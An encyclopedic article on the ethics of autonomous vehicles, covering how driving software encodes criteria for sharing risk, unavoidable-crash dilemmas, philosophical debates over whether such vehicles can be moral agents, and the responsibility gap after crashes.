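# Moral agency and the moral rules of autonomous vehicles

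## What an autonomous vehicle decides and where its rules come from

An autonomous vehicle is a road vehicle that drives itself for some or all of a journey. Its automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that drive it, performs the whole driving task without a human driver under stated conditions, such as in a mapped city or on a particular class of road. The choice of a speed or a position on the road moves some of the risk of driving from one person to another. An ADS makes such choices by rule, or by something that works like a rule, so its software has moral content even if nobody intended it. Philosophers, engineers and lawyers disagree about what that content should be, who should decide it, and whether a vehicle could ever be a moral agent, meaning a being that can act for moral reasons and can fairly be held responsible for what it does.

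Automated vehicles first drove on public roads in 1994, according to Goodall's *Ethical Decision Making During Automated Vehicle Crashes* (2014). Twenty years later, Goodall knew of no published research on how such a vehicle should crash when it cannot avoid crashing.

### From sensors to steering

An ADS repeats the same cycle many times a second. Cameras, radar and often lidar (which measures distance with laser light) scan the surroundings, and software turns the signals into a list of objects, each with a type, a position and a velocity. The software then predicts where each moving object could be over the next few seconds, usually as several possible paths with a probability for each. Next, planning software compares candidate paths for the vehicle, each with a speed at every point, and selects one. Many planners score the paths with a formula called a cost function and select the path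 with the lowest score. Control software turns the selected path into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, a UN News account of the first global regulations for these systems, which a UN forum adopted in June 2026, lists the driving tasks as steering, accelerating, decelerating and signalling. Some newer systems use one neural network trained to do several steps of the cycle, and these systems may have no separate formula for an engineer to read.

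An autonomous vehicle "decides" only in the sense that its software compares options and the vehicle carries one out. Most of the moral content is in planning, but some is in sensing and prediction. If the sensing software recognises people in wheelchairs less reliably than people on foot, wheelchair users face extra risk before the planner scores any paths. The prediction software's estimate of how likely a child on the kerb is to step out also affects the child's risk before that point.

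SAE International, an association of automotive engineers, sorts driving automation into six levels. At Levels 0 to 2 a human drives, perhaps with help such as lane centring. At Level 3 the system drives in some conditions but a human has to take over on request. A Level 4 system needs no human within its stated conditions, and a Level 5 system would need none anywhere. Today's robotaxis are Level 4, and the moral questions are mostly about them.

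Level 3 is also included, because handing control to the driver takes time. Goodall cites American road-design guidance that gives a driver 200 to 400 metres to take in a complicated situation and react at 100 km/h, or roughly 7 to 14 seconds. These times are at the generous end of the range, and many crashes unfold in far less. Goodall therefore expects the computer to keep control in dangerous situations and during crashes, even with someone behind the wheel.

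The word "autonomous" can mislead. In everyday speech it means little more than that nobody in the car is driving. Kirchmair (2023), in *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars*, points out that in law and philosophy it means self-government, which a car running on pre-programmed decisions does not have. The paper also notes that SAE no longer uses the word for Level 5.

### Driverless cars in late 2026

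Driverless cars are now routine in some cities but absent from most. The largest American operator is Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet. It provides more than half a million rides a week (Nusca 2026, *What California regulators want from Waymo*) and runs in 15 US cities (Hong 2026, *Waymo's backers valued it at $126 billion*). Its fleet is still small, at roughly 4,000 cars (Stumpf 2026, *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027*). Data from California's utilities regulator show 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September alone (Hubbard 2026, *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*). The Chinese company Baidu has taken its Apollo Go service to 30 cities, some only for testing, and its vehicles covered about 34 million autonomous kilometres in the third quarter (杨 2026, *百度Q3财报*, a report on Baidu's results).

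Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver through June 2026. They were involved in 0.67 injury-causing crashes per million miles, compared with 3.77 for human drivers on comparable surface streets. The company acknowledges that the comparison is imperfect because it has to adjust for the many human crashes missing from police records, but the gap is too wide for that adjustment to explain.

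On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several had entered an active construction closure. Waymo then paused driverless freeway rides in all its markets. Nusca also mentions that remote staff can step in when a car has a problem. They can help with a blocked street, but they can hardly help in the last second before a collision, when the car has to rely on what its software already contains.

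### Passing a cyclist

When an ADS passes a cyclist on a two-lane road while a car approaches from the other direction, giving the cyclist more room means leaving less for the car. Suppose the road has 1.2 metres of spare width when all three are side by side. The ADS could leave 90 centimetres to the cyclist and 30 to the oncoming car, or 60 to each.

If the vehicle leaves equal room on both sides, the cyclist still bears more of the risk, because the oncoming driver is protected by a car body. At 50 km/h the vehicle has nearly three times the kinetic energy it has at 30 km/h, so any contact will probably do more damage, though passing more slowly keeps it beside the cyclist for longer. It could also wait behind the cyclist until the other car has gone. The passenger would then lose a few seconds, and the traffic behind would have to brake, with some added chance of a rear-end collision.

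Whatever the ADS does here follows from an ethical criterion, a rule or measure that ranks a vehicle's options by how they treat the people affected. One such criterion is equal clearance. Another is equal risk, which gives the cyclist more room. A third is least total harm, which can differ from equal risk when a small extra danger to one person makes several others much safer. An engineer who sets a minimum passing distance is making an ethical choice, even if they think of it as ordinary tuning.

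Nearly every pass ends without injury, whichever criterion applies. Over millions of passes, though, the choice of criterion leads to a few more injuries in one group and a few fewer in another. The way a fleet divides the space is a policy because its shared software does it the same way every time, whereas human drivers each do it a little differently and mostly without thinking about it.

An ADS could make everyone safer and still put an unfair share of the remaining risk on one group, and an overall crash rate would not reveal it. By Waymo's figures, its vehicles had 93% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than the human benchmark over the same distance, 86% fewer with cyclists (nine crashes against 65) and 82% fewer with motorcyclists. The Waymo counts behind these percentages are only seven, nine and eight crashes, too few to rank the three groups by how much safer they are.

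### Unavoidable harm and the trolley problem

An unavoidable-harm case is one in which every option open to the vehicle puts someone at serious risk. Better technology should make such cases rarer, but it cannot eliminate them as long as vehicles share the road with people and animals that move unpredictably. Goodall's plainest example of an unpreventable crash is an automated vehicle waiting at a traffic signal, boxed in on all sides, while a distracted truck driver approaches from behind. Even with complete information about the scene and instant reactions, the vehicle could still be hit. Waymo's rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles comes to about 180 crashes in all, regardless of fault, and 88 of them were front-to-rear collisions between vehicles.

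The boxed-in car has next to nothing to choose between. Goodall's other example, adapted from one by the psychologist Gary Marcus, does offer a choice. An automated vehicle is crossing a two-lane bridge when an oncoming bus veers into its lane. It has three options:

- It can swerve left off the bridge, which guarantees a severe crash but involves no other vehicle.
- It can hit the bus head-on, for a moderate crash that involves both vehicles.
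- It can try to squeeze past on the right. If the bus corrects its course, which is unlikely by then, nobody is hurt. If it does not, the two collide off-centre, and that is more dangerous than meeting squarely.

A criterion that always puts the safety of people outside the vehicle first sends the car off the bridge. A criterion that minimises expected harm probably favours the head-on crash, depending on how likely the bus is to correct its course and how many people are aboard. To apply the second criterion, the planner has to weight the badness of each outcome by its likelihood. Goodall considers the likelihoods the hardest part technically and the badness the hardest part morally, because someone has to put death, injury and property damage on a single scale. A human driver on the bridge reacts in a fraction of a second, while the vehicle's logic may have been written months or years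 earlier.

Discussions of such cases usually turn to the trolley problem, a thought experiment that the philosophers Philippa Foot and Judith Jarvis Thomson made famous. A runaway trolley will kill five people unless someone diverts it to a side track, where it will kill one. Most people accept diverting the trolley, but far fewer accept pushing a bystander into its path to stop it, although this would also kill one person to save five. The philosophical problem is to explain why the two cases should differ.

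Lawyers discussed similar cases earlier, and Kirchmair uses them to show how much depends on the question being asked. In 1915 the German jurist Josef Kohler imagined a motorist who cannot stop in time and can only steer, with people straight ahead and on both sides. In 1951 Hans Welzel described a railway official who diverts a runaway freight car away from a full passenger train and onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Both wanted to know whether the law should punish the person afterwards. Foot and Thomson were asking a different question, and none of the four was working out what to install in a fleet of cars beforehand. Kirchmair's complaint that the debate about vehicles conflates these questions seems right. The trolley cases also differ from the vehicle's situation on the bridge because they stipulate what will happen, while the vehicle has only estimates.

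The hard cases are still relevant, and Kirchmair agrees. Cars that together drive millions of kilometres will eventually meet very strange situations. More importantly, in both the cyclist case and the bus case, someone has to decide in advance what chance of a collision is acceptable in a given manoeuvre, depending on how much harm it would cause.

### What "its own moral rules" could mean

Writers on the subject sometimes suggest that each vehicle could end up with its own moral rules. The result would be fragmentation, in which vehicles sharing a road follow different ethical criteria. The suggestion can mean at least three things, which are easy to confuse.

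On the single-car reading, two vehicles of the same make and model would treat the same cyclist differently. That could happen if each car kept learning from its own journeys, or if the two ran different software versions. This reading has little support where an operator installs the same fixed version on every car.

Under the owner reading, each owner or passenger uses a personal ethics setting to choose how the vehicle acts when harm is unavoidable, for instance whether it puts the people inside first. This reading fits robotaxis badly. The company runs the whole fleet, so there is no private owner to choose, and passengers can choose only if the company offers them options.

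On the fleet reading, all of one manufacturer's cars behave alike but differ from another manufacturer's. Kirchmair mentions a Mercedes representative who said that the company's self-driving cars would prioritize their owners' safety over that of pedestrians, for example. The fleet reading would be true if a rival adopted the opposite policy. It would also be true if two manufacturers' engineers set different passing distances without ever discussing ethics.

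A rule can get into the vehicle in three ways. Engineers can write it, as with a minimum distance to cyclists. A user can choose it from a menu. It can also come from training, as part of a learned policy, which is driving behaviour that results from data or trial and error rather than a written rule. For example, a system that learned from human drivers may pass cyclists about as closely as those drivers did, even though nobody chose that distance. In practice the sources mix, because engineers write the user's menu, select the training data, and can add a written limit to a learned policy.

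The source does not settle which reading is true. Two fleets can differ because of written numbers or training data, and a single car can gradually diverge from other cars in its fleet through learning, or differ because its owner changed a setting. The cause of the difference affects how an inspector can examine it. An inspector can read a written rule and may find a record of a user's choice, but mostly has to assess a learned policy by watching how the vehicle drives, in tests or on the road.

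The readings themselves call for different evidence and different remedies:

| Reading | Evidence that would bear on it | Possible remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Single car | Whether cars keep learning after they leave the factory; how two cars of one model handle the same scene | Control over updates, with tests of each version before release |
| Owner | Whether anyone offers such a setting; what people choose when they have one | A ban, a narrower menu, or one setting that the state prescribes for all |
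| Fleet | How different makers' vehicles drive in matched situations | A limit that binds every maker |

A survey showing that buyers want a car that protects them first is evidence about which rules owners would choose. It does not establish that any two fleets on the road behave differently. Remedies can also address some sources of a car's behavior and miss others. Kirchmair argues that the law, rather than manufacturers or private individuals, must decide how cars act in life-and-death dilemmas. That would cover settings offered to owners and policies announced by manufacturers. It is less clear how it would apply to a passing distance that a car learned from training data and that no one chose.

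## Whether an autonomous vehicle can be a moral agent

When a car has learned its passing distance from data and no engineer picked the number, we might say that the car picked it. If that were literally true, the car would be a moral agent and might deserve the blame for a pass that went wrong. Philosophers disagree about whether a car can be a moral agent, partly because they define the term differently. *Moral Agency without Consciousness* (Semler, 2025) collects several definitions. For Vinit Haksar, moral agents are those whom we expect to meet the demands of morality. For Gary Watson, they are beings that can act competently in moral matters, govern themselves and answer to others. Semler's own definition is close to the one given earlier.

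That definition requires both acting for moral reasons and being responsible. Someone who returns a lost wallet only for the reward does the right thing, but not for a moral reason. After a crash, people care about the responsibility requirement because they want to know whether anyone has to answer for what happened. A moral agent also differs from a moral patient, which is a being that others can wrong. Most adults are both, while a newborn baby is only a patient.

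### Two meanings of "autonomous"

Sullins, in *When Is a Robot a Moral Agent?*, uses "autonomous" in the engineering sense, meaning that the robot is not under the direct control of any other agent or user. A robotaxi meets this condition for most of a journey, but would fail it whenever a remote worker took over the steering, because Sullins excludes robots that are temporarily working by remote control.

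For the eighteenth-century philosopher Immanuel Kant, autonomy meant giving oneself the law. An autonomous person works out by reason what is morally required, accepts it as binding on everyone, and acts on it without an outside authority commanding it. Someone who acts on every passing impulse is independent, but not autonomous in Kant's sense.

Operating without human help and governing oneself are two kinds of autonomy, and either can exist without the other. Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, points out that slaves can be morally responsible agents although other people control their lives. A tornado needs no human help, but it does not govern itself. Véliz argues that self-driving cars don't govern themselves either, since a car cannot develop a wish to see the countryside and disobey an owner who has to get to work. Moving from Level 4 to Level 5 would let a car drive in more places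 but bring it no closer to Kant's idea of autonomy. A car that refused to take its passenger to a burglary because it judged burglary wrong would be much closer, even if it needed remote help at every blocked street.

The two senses of "autonomous" can make an invalid argument look valid: autonomous agents are responsible for what they do; this car is autonomous; so this car is responsible for what it does. The first premise is plausible only in Kant's sense and the second is true only in the engineers' sense, so the conclusion does not follow. Véliz uses the computer scientist Noel Sharkey's phrase for such terms, "linguistic Trojan horses", because they bring in human concepts that do not apply to the machine. This mistake occurs in the literature on cars. Véliz quotes Mark Coeckelbergh, who wrote in 2016 that all agency passes to the self-driving car.

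### Moor's four kinds of ethical machine

A yes-or-no answer may be too crude, because machines differ a good deal in how they handle moral matters. The philosopher James Moor proposed a widely used classification, which *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots* (2009) sets out with examples:

- An ethical impact agent has good or bad effects on people, whether or not anyone intended them. A digital watch qualifies if it gets its owner to appointments on time.
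- An implicit ethical agent has ethical considerations built into its design, usually for safety or security. Cash machines have to pay out the right amount, and cockpit alarms warn pilots about the ground or another plane.
- An explicit ethical agent can identify ethical information in many kinds of situation, apply general principles to it, and find a reasonable answer when the principles conflict.
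- A full ethical agent can do all this and also has consciousness, free will and intentionality, which means having thoughts that are about something. Normal adults are the main example.

Moor describes explicit ethical agents as acting from ethics, not merely according to it. Misselhorn (2022), in *Artificial Moral Agents*, compares this with Kant's distinction between acting from duty and acting in conformity with it. Kant's example of mere conformity was a merchant who treats customers honestly because it is good for business. Misselhorn places explicit agents between this merchant and a person who acts from duty. Explicit agents would process morally relevant facts as morally relevant, but they have no will, and no inclinations that could conflict with the moral law.

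A present-day robotaxi is certainly an ethical impact agent, and also an implicit one, since its designers built in safe following distances and braking for pedestrians. Moor classed autopilots as implicit agents in *The nature, importance, and difficulty of machine ethics* (2006). But a robotaxi does more than a cockpit alarm, because its planner weighs the risk to a cyclist against the risk to an oncoming driver in scenes no engineer has seen. This looks a little like resolving a conflict of principles.

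An autonomous vehicle still fits best among the implicit agents. Its planner compares quantities such as clearance and probability of collision, and people either set the weight of each quantity or chose the training that determined it. An ordinary planner does not represent an injury to a cyclist as unfair or wrong. Software with a separate term for the fair distribution of risk would be partway towards explicit agency, and the difference between implicit and explicit agents is probably one of degree.

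Moor suggested testing a robot's ethical competence either by comparing its decisions with those of people or by asking it to justify them. He thought justifications would be more credible evidence, because people disagree about ethics. A robotaxi could supply a log showing that its chosen path scored best, but the log would not justify the scoring. A car with an onboard language model might do better and talk fluently about fairness to cyclists, but this would count as evidence of ethical competence only if the reasons it gave were the ones that determined how the car drove.

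Misselhorn also reports a scheme by Wendell Wallach and Colin Allen that separates autonomy, in the engineering sense, from sensitivity to ethical matters. A hammer has neither. A child safety lock has some ethical sensitivity but no autonomy. An autopilot has plenty of autonomy but little ethical sensitivity, and the reverse is true of a program that teaches medical ethics. A robotaxi's ability to cross a city unaided is therefore poor evidence of moral capacity.

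Critics have objected to both the weaker and the stronger categories on Moor's scale. Wandmacher (2016), in *The Bright Line of Ethical Agency*, argues that the weaker "agents" are not agents. Misselhorn largely agrees about watches and cash machines, whose moral qualities come from their users or designers. Véliz argues that explicit and full ethical agents are the same thing, because only something that can feel could identify ethical problems and respond to them adequately. If both objections succeed, only two groups remain, moral agents and things that merely affect people, and the robotaxi is in the second group.

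### The functional case for artificial moral agents

The best-known argument for counting some machines as moral agents does not require them to have minds. Floridi and Sanders (2004), in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents*, call this "mind-less morality". They propose three criteria for agency. An agent is interactive if it responds to a stimulus by changing its state. It is autonomous if it can also change its state without a stimulus, a third sense of the word that requires even less than the other two. It is adaptable if it can change the rules by which it changes state.

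Whether a system meets these criteria depends on the level of abstraction, which is the set of features an observer uses to describe it. A passenger describes a robotaxi by where it goes and how hard it brakes, while an engineer describes its modules, parameters and software versions. Sullins, summarising the view, adds that at a low enough level we could not ascribe agency even to ourselves, because an observer would see only the mechanical operations of our bodies.

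Floridi and Sanders then define morality by a threshold on the observed features. An agent is good if all its actions respect the threshold and evil if any action violates it. Suppose the feature is clearance to cyclists and the threshold is one metre. A car that passes a thousand cyclists at more than a metre and one at 80 centimetres is evil by this definition. Floridi and Sanders want a notion that applies to software with measurable outputs, even though calling such a car evil sounds absurd in the usual sense of the word. They state that their moral agents need not have free will, mental states or responsibility.

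The approach has practical attractions. After a crash, investigators can trace the harm to a particular software version and take it off the road without a theory of what goes on inside a machine. Floridi and Sanders call an agent accountable if it is the source of a good or bad outcome, and responsible only if it also has the right intentional states. It can also be awkward to treat every output as the designers' own act. Misselhorn's example is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat some of the world's best Go players. Its programmers wrote its algorithms but could not anticipate every move, and Misselhorn thinks "artificial agent" is a sensible name for such a system.

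Sullins builds on this position by asking whether a robot is free of direct control, whether we can make sense of its behaviour only by attributing to it an intention to do good or harm, and whether its behaviour makes sense only if it has a responsibility to someone. The robot need only appear to have the relevant intentions and beliefs. By these criteria a robotaxi has a fair claim to moral agency, since it does a taxi driver's job and passengers naturally say that it "wanted" to let a cyclist go first. The criterion about intentions is the doubtful one, because an engineer could explain the same behaviour from the planner's scores alone.

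Under the original three criteria, whether a robotaxi is a moral agent depends on how much the observer knows about its maintenance. The car is interactive, and it can change state without a stimulus, for example on a timer. But if the operator installs a fixed software version, the car does not change its own rules. A monthly passenger will notice that it drives differently after an update, which may pass for adaptation at the passenger's level of abstraction, while at the engineer's level people changed the rules. Floridi and Sanders accept this relativity as part of the method. It is much harder to accept in a definition meant to help decide whom to blame, because blame should not depend on how closely someone examines the car.

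Véliz objects to any separation of accountability from responsibility. On this view, morality is about evaluation, and calling something a moral agent already means treating it as a proper target of praise or blame. Floridi and Sanders have identified a real category, sources of harm that someone can find and correct, but something can belong to it without acting for moral reasons or having to answer for what it does.

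### Intentions of one's own

Deborah Johnson's objection in *Computer systems* (2006) starts from a traditional account of action, in which an action requires an agent with an internal state, an outward movement, a causal link from the state to the movement, an effect on the world, and a moral patient whom the effect can help or harm. A robotaxi braking for a child seems to meet these conditions, because a prediction inside its software causes the car to slow down, which makes the child safer.

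An autonomous vehicle lacks the kind of internal state that moral agency requires. That state must be mental and must include what Johnson calls an intending to act. Johnson imagines John and Jack, who have the same beliefs and desires about a woman named Mary and the same gun within reach. John forms the intention to shoot, but Jack does not. The difference comes from their freedom. Without such freedom, there is behaviour but no action for which anyone could be responsible.

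Johnson argues that designer, artefact and user act together, which makes the computer a "moral entity", something that belongs in moral evaluation without being an agent by itself. When a landmine kills a child years after a war, neither its designer nor the soldiers who laid it meant to kill that child, but their intentions explain why the mine was there and why it exploded. Johnson applies the same analysis to a program that learns, because it learns in the way that someone designed it to learn.

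The appeal to freedom is the weak point in Johnson's argument. Johnson admits that human freedom is somewhat mysterious, and says we have no way of knowing whether an unpredictable machine could be free as humans are. This would justify saying that we cannot tell whether computer systems can be moral agents, but Johnson concludes that they *never* can. Sullins makes a related point against Selmer Bringsjord, whose laboratory programmed a robot called PERI to either hold or drop a globe. Bringsjord argued that PERI chooses nothing, because its program or a random factor settles what it does. Sullins replies that upbringing, culture and brain chemistry shape people too, so the argument would also rule out human moral agents. Semler adds that an intention may just be a kind of plan, and a plan needs no special inner feeling.

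Hakli and Mäkelä, in *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, offer a way to defend Johnson's conclusion without the mystery. They argue that a robot could have every capacity that moral agency requires and still not be responsible, because it was engineered as a product. They draw on the philosopher Alfred Mele, who holds that responsibility depends partly on how a person came by their values. Someone brainwashed into their values overnight is in a different position from someone who grew into the same values. The natural reply is that children do not choose their first values either, and that what matters is whether they can later examine and revise them. A future machine might be able to do this, but a robotaxi cannot reconsider how much room cyclists deserve. It can only receive new software, or more data if its makers let it go on learning. Johnson's "never" therefore goes too far, but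 the objection holds against robotaxis.

### The capacity to feel

Véliz uses a thought experiment about zombies to argue that moral agency requires feeling. In philosophy, a zombie is an imaginary duplicate of a human being that behaves exactly like one but experiences nothing. A *moral* zombie would give to charity and keep its promises, or betray and injure people, without any pity or guilt. Véliz argues that it could not be a moral agent, because acting for a moral reason requires valuing something, and valuing anything requires the ability to feel. Algorithms feel nothing, so they cannot act for moral reasons.

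Véliz gives the example of a robot that offers to carry somebody's heavy shopping. The strain in the person's arms only triggers an instruction. It is not a reason for the robot, which has no idea what aching arms are like. Véliz writes that an algorithm's "values" would at most be items on a list, perhaps each with a numerical weight. That is close to a literal description of a cost function, in which a cyclist's vulnerability appears as a larger number that means nothing to the car.

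Semler's paper is the most thorough reply so far. It imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent but has no consciousness, and it goes through the capacities the robot would need:

- It must be able to act. People press the brake while driving without being aware of each press, and believing that Switzerland is a country does not feel like anything.
- It needs moral concepts, including that of pain. Someone who has never felt pain could still know that those in pain want it to stop, how it changes what they do, and that causing it is bad.
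- It must respond to moral reasons. If a short cut home would injure a bystander, it has to notice the bystander, count the injury against the short cut, and choose differently because of it.
- It needs moral understanding, for which Semler uses a list by the philosopher Alison Hills. The abilities on it include following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in one's own words, and drawing the right conclusion in a similar but new case.

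None of this obviously requires feeling. Véliz answers that a moral agent needs to know what pain and pleasure are like, but does not need to have felt every kind of pain. A woman who has never given birth can sympathise with one in labour because she has been in pain herself. Semler responds that this limited experience explains very little. People who have never been refugees understand why being a refugee matters morally, and people who cannot imagine what an octopus feels can see that it is wrong to make one suffer.

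The people in those examples are all conscious, however, so the examples cannot show that understanding is possible without any experience. Semler concedes this. No existing being has moral understanding without consciousness, and the claim that one could exist is partly speculative. But because of Semler's argument, anyone who thinks feeling is necessary now has to explain why knowledge of pain from the outside is not enough.

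Robotaxis still do not qualify as moral agents under Semler's argument, because they lack most of what is on the list. But the reason for excluding them becomes a lack of understanding, which people can test for, rather than a lack of feeling, for which there is no agreed test. A robotaxi detects a pedestrian and changes course, which is a start on responding to reasons, but it has no concept of wrongness and cannot explain why close passes are wrong. It also could not get from giving cyclists room to seeing why it should not cut through a funeral procession, unless someone had trained or programmed it for processions.

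### Standing to be blamed

A third objection concerns punishment. Robert Sparrow argued in *Killer Robots* (2007) that we can hold something responsible only if it could deserve punishment, and that punishment makes no sense for a machine that cannot suffer. Véliz agrees, arguing that locking a robot in a cell would not punish it, because losing one's freedom is a punishment only for a being that values freedom.

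Blame covers more than punishment. A victim may want an explanation, an apology, compensation, or a change of conduct. Semler describes a zombie that has harmed someone, knows that it did wrong, can say why, and offers to compensate the victim. Practices that work by making a wrongdoer feel bad would be pointless with such a being, but it is not clear why it should escape responsibility altogether. Semler accepts that this will not persuade philosophers who, like P. F. Strawson, consider emotions central to responsibility.

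A robotaxi has no money of its own and no view of what happened, so it can do none of the things that make the zombie a plausible target of blame. Moor suggested holding ethical robots that fall short of full agency causally responsible, then repairing or reprogramming them. That is sensible, but it treats the robot the same way a mechanic treats worn brakes, as a fault to be fixed.

### A thermostat, a guide dog, a child, a company and a robotaxi

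One way to check these criteria is to apply them to cases most people already have an opinion about. The answers below are the most natural, though several are debatable.

| Case | Interactive, autonomous and adaptable? | Forms intentions of its own? | Can feel? | Can answer for what it does? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Thermostat | Only a model that learns | No | No | No |
| Guide dog | Yes | Perhaps, in a simple way | Yes | No |
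| Small child | Yes | Yes | Yes | Hardly, but increasingly |
| Company | Yes | Through its members | Only its members can | Yes, in ordinary practice |
| Robotaxi | Depends on the level of abstraction | No | No | No |

Learning thermostats pose a problem for Floridi and Sanders's account of moral agency. A simple thermostat only reacts to temperature, but one that learns when its owners are at home and starts heating before they return meets all three criteria. If it lets a frail person's bedroom go cold, it also crosses a moral threshold. It may therefore have a better claim to moral agency than a robotaxi running fixed software, even though the robotaxi carries people through traffic. Few people would accept that ranking, which suggests that the criteria identify something other than moral agency.

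Sullins gives the example of guide dogs, which resemble a technology because humans breed and train them, yet people praise the dog as well as the trainer for the help it gives. Sullins suggests two explanations. One is that anything that performs its function well shares in the value of what it makes possible, which would also be true of a good white cane. The other is that the dog has wants of its own, and with them perhaps "some meagre moral responsibilities". But if a guide dog leads its owner into traffic, people retrain it or ask what went wrong in its training, and no one asks the dog to justify what it did. Feeling is not sufficient for moral agency, and Véliz claims only that it is necessary.

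A two-year-old who throws a block at a brother meets Johnson's conditions for an action, at least if those conditions do not require a very developed kind of freedom. According to Semler, toddlers can act but do not yet have moral concepts. Parents respond by explaining, and by expecting a little more each year, in the hope that the child will mature, but people do not treat robotaxis this way.

Companies are the hardest case for the view that moral agency requires feeling. A company has no experiences beyond those of its members, but people routinely blame companies and often seem right to. Defenders of the requirement can answer that conscious people do the company's thinking. Semler leaves open whether companies are moral agents, but thinks that if they are not, lack of consciousness will not be the reason. Either way, a company that operates driverless cars differs sharply from the cars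 themselves. When California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways in November 2026, the order was useful because the company, unlike its cars, could read it, argue about it and change the software.

### The responsibility gap

If the car cannot be held responsible for a crash, people must be, but some philosophers doubt that anyone fairly could. Andreas Matthias named this problem in *The Responsibility Gap* (2004). He assumes that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they know enough about its behaviour and have enough control over it. The maker or operator of an ordinary machine usually meets this condition. But a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can behave in ways that neither could predict, so neither meets it. He concludes that society must either give up such machines or live with the gap.

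Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. Suppose an autonomous aircraft bombs soldiers who have surrendered. The programmers could not foresee what it would learn, and may have warned the army about that. The commanding officer sent it out but did not choose the target. The aircraft cannot deserve punishment. Sparrow concludes that using such weapons is wrong, because a just war requires that someone can be responsible for the deaths it causes.

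Sparrow's conclusion does not apply directly to roads, where people already accept that some deaths are nobody's fault. For example, a driver who has an unforeseeable heart attack and hits a pedestrian has done no wrong. A responsibility gap on the road is worrying mainly if it extends to cases in which somebody was careless, or if it leaves the injured without help.

The gap is also easy to confuse with the difficulty of identifying who was at fault. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* explains that modern activities divide tasks among many people and machines, which makes it hard to link one person to the eventual harm. A robotaxi's driving depends on people who make maps, label images, tune the planner and approve releases. After a crash, it may be very hard to find out whose mistake contributed to it, but someone may still have made one.

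Johnson would deny most of Matthias's responsibility gap, because designers and users who do not know exactly what their system will do are responsible for taking that risk with other people. This argument is convincing for a large fleet, since an operator that cannot predict a particular crash can still estimate how many there will be. At Waymo's reported rate of 0.67 injury crashes per million miles, another 100 million miles would bring about 67. It is fair to ask the company whether that risk is low enough and whether it falls on the right people. But the company does not necessarily deserve blame for each of the 67 crashes, since some would happen however carefully it had worked.

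Matthias's argument is strongest for a car that keeps changing its own behaviour after its makers have tested it. *Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* (2008), a response to Floridi and Sanders, similarly asks whether a designer could stop being responsible for an agent that rewrites its own program. The designer still seems responsible, because releasing a car that may rewrite its driving rules on public roads is itself a decision, and a riskier one than releasing a car that cannot.

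Sven Nyholm's *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* (2018) answers the problem by looking at how people and cars work together. Nyholm grants that a self-driving car has limited agency, since it pursues goals in a particular domain and follows certain principles. But it defers to the people who set its goals, supervise it, and can stop or change it. Nyholm compares this with an adult and a child who rob a bank together on the adult's initiative, where the child does part of the work but the adult should be held responsible.

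Who the supervisor is depends on the vehicle. It may be the driver in a car that still needs one to watch the road. In a robotaxi, the passenger chooses little beyond the destination, while the company monitors the fleet and decides when to change the software. Nobody supervises the last second before a collision, but the company supervises the policy the car follows in that second and can change it after seeing the results. Nyholm's account is less helpful about dividing responsibility when a manufacturer, a software supplier and an operator all have some control.

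Alexander Hevelke and Julian Nida-Rümelin, in *Responsibility for Crashes of Autonomous Vehicles* (2015), were more concerned with who should bear the cost of a crash. They worried that making manufacturers liable for every crash could discourage them from developing cars that would save lives. They considered giving users a duty to watch the road and intervene, but thought this fair only as long as people could prevent accidents that way. Such a duty would also take away much of the benefit for people who cannot drive, such as blind people. They proposed instead that all users share the liability through compulsory insurance or a tax, because everyone who uses such a car exposes others to a small risk and it is largely luck whose car ends up in a crash.

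A compensation fund paid for by passengers would work easily enough with robotaxis, where the operator could add the contribution to the fare. An injured cyclist would not have to prove that anybody was at fault. But the fund would settle only who pays. If the company had set the passing distance carelessly, the cyclist would also have a complaint against particular people, which money from all the passengers would not answer. A sensible arrangement would therefore need both the fund and some way of finding out whether anyone had been careless. Which party is liable by statute is a separate matter.

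Blaming the car would make things worse. Véliz's main practical worry is that blaming algorithms excuses the people who designed, commissioned and audited them, and encourages those people to be reckless. Even if everyone involved tests carefully, there will probably still be a few crashes that no one could have foreseen. Blaming the car would add nothing in those cases, where the injured person needs compensation and the engineers need to find out what happened.

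### Carrying a rule without being its author

A vehicle can follow a moral criterion without being a moral agent. A cash machine enforces a daily withdrawal limit that the bank set, and a customer who thinks the limit unfair complains to the bank. Similarly, a robotaxi that always gives cyclists a metre and a half applies a judgement about how much their safety is worth compared with other people's time. That judgement can be good or bad, and cyclists can object to it, whether or not the car understands anything.

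A vehicle's moral rules may come from an engineer, an executive, a lawmaker, or an owner who chose a setting. If the vehicle learned from human drivers what distance to keep, perhaps no one chose that distance, but people still decided what to test for and approved the software for the road. Today's vehicles do not give themselves moral rules, so a vehicle can have "its own" rules only in the sense that they are in that vehicle and perhaps not in others.

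## How an ethical criterion is written into driving software

When engineers write a moral rule themselves, they usually write it into the planner as either a hard constraint or a weighted penalty. A hard constraint excludes certain paths, such as any that pass within a metre of a cyclist. With weighted penalties, the planner adds to a path's score for every centimetre closer to the cyclist and every second of delay, and the car drives the path with the lowest score.

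### Constraints and costs

A constraint applies regardless of the consequences. With a firm one-metre rule, a car will follow a slow cyclist for ten minutes rather than pass at 99 centimetres. A penalty sets a rate at which one thing can be traded for another. If passing 10 centimetres closer adds 2 points and a minute of delay adds 3, the software treats 10 centimetres of the cyclist's clearance as equal to 40 seconds of the passenger's time.

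Planners often combine hard constraints with penalties to be minimized. *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues, 2022) describes planners that search for the best path over about the next ten seconds. Such a planner might treat traffic law or collision avoidance as a hard constraint and penalize a rough ride.

Constraints cause trouble when no path satisfies all of them, because the software then needs a fallback. They also ignore probability. A car that must avoid other vehicles above all else may accelerate for a 1% chance of escaping a crash, even though braking would have made the crash mild.

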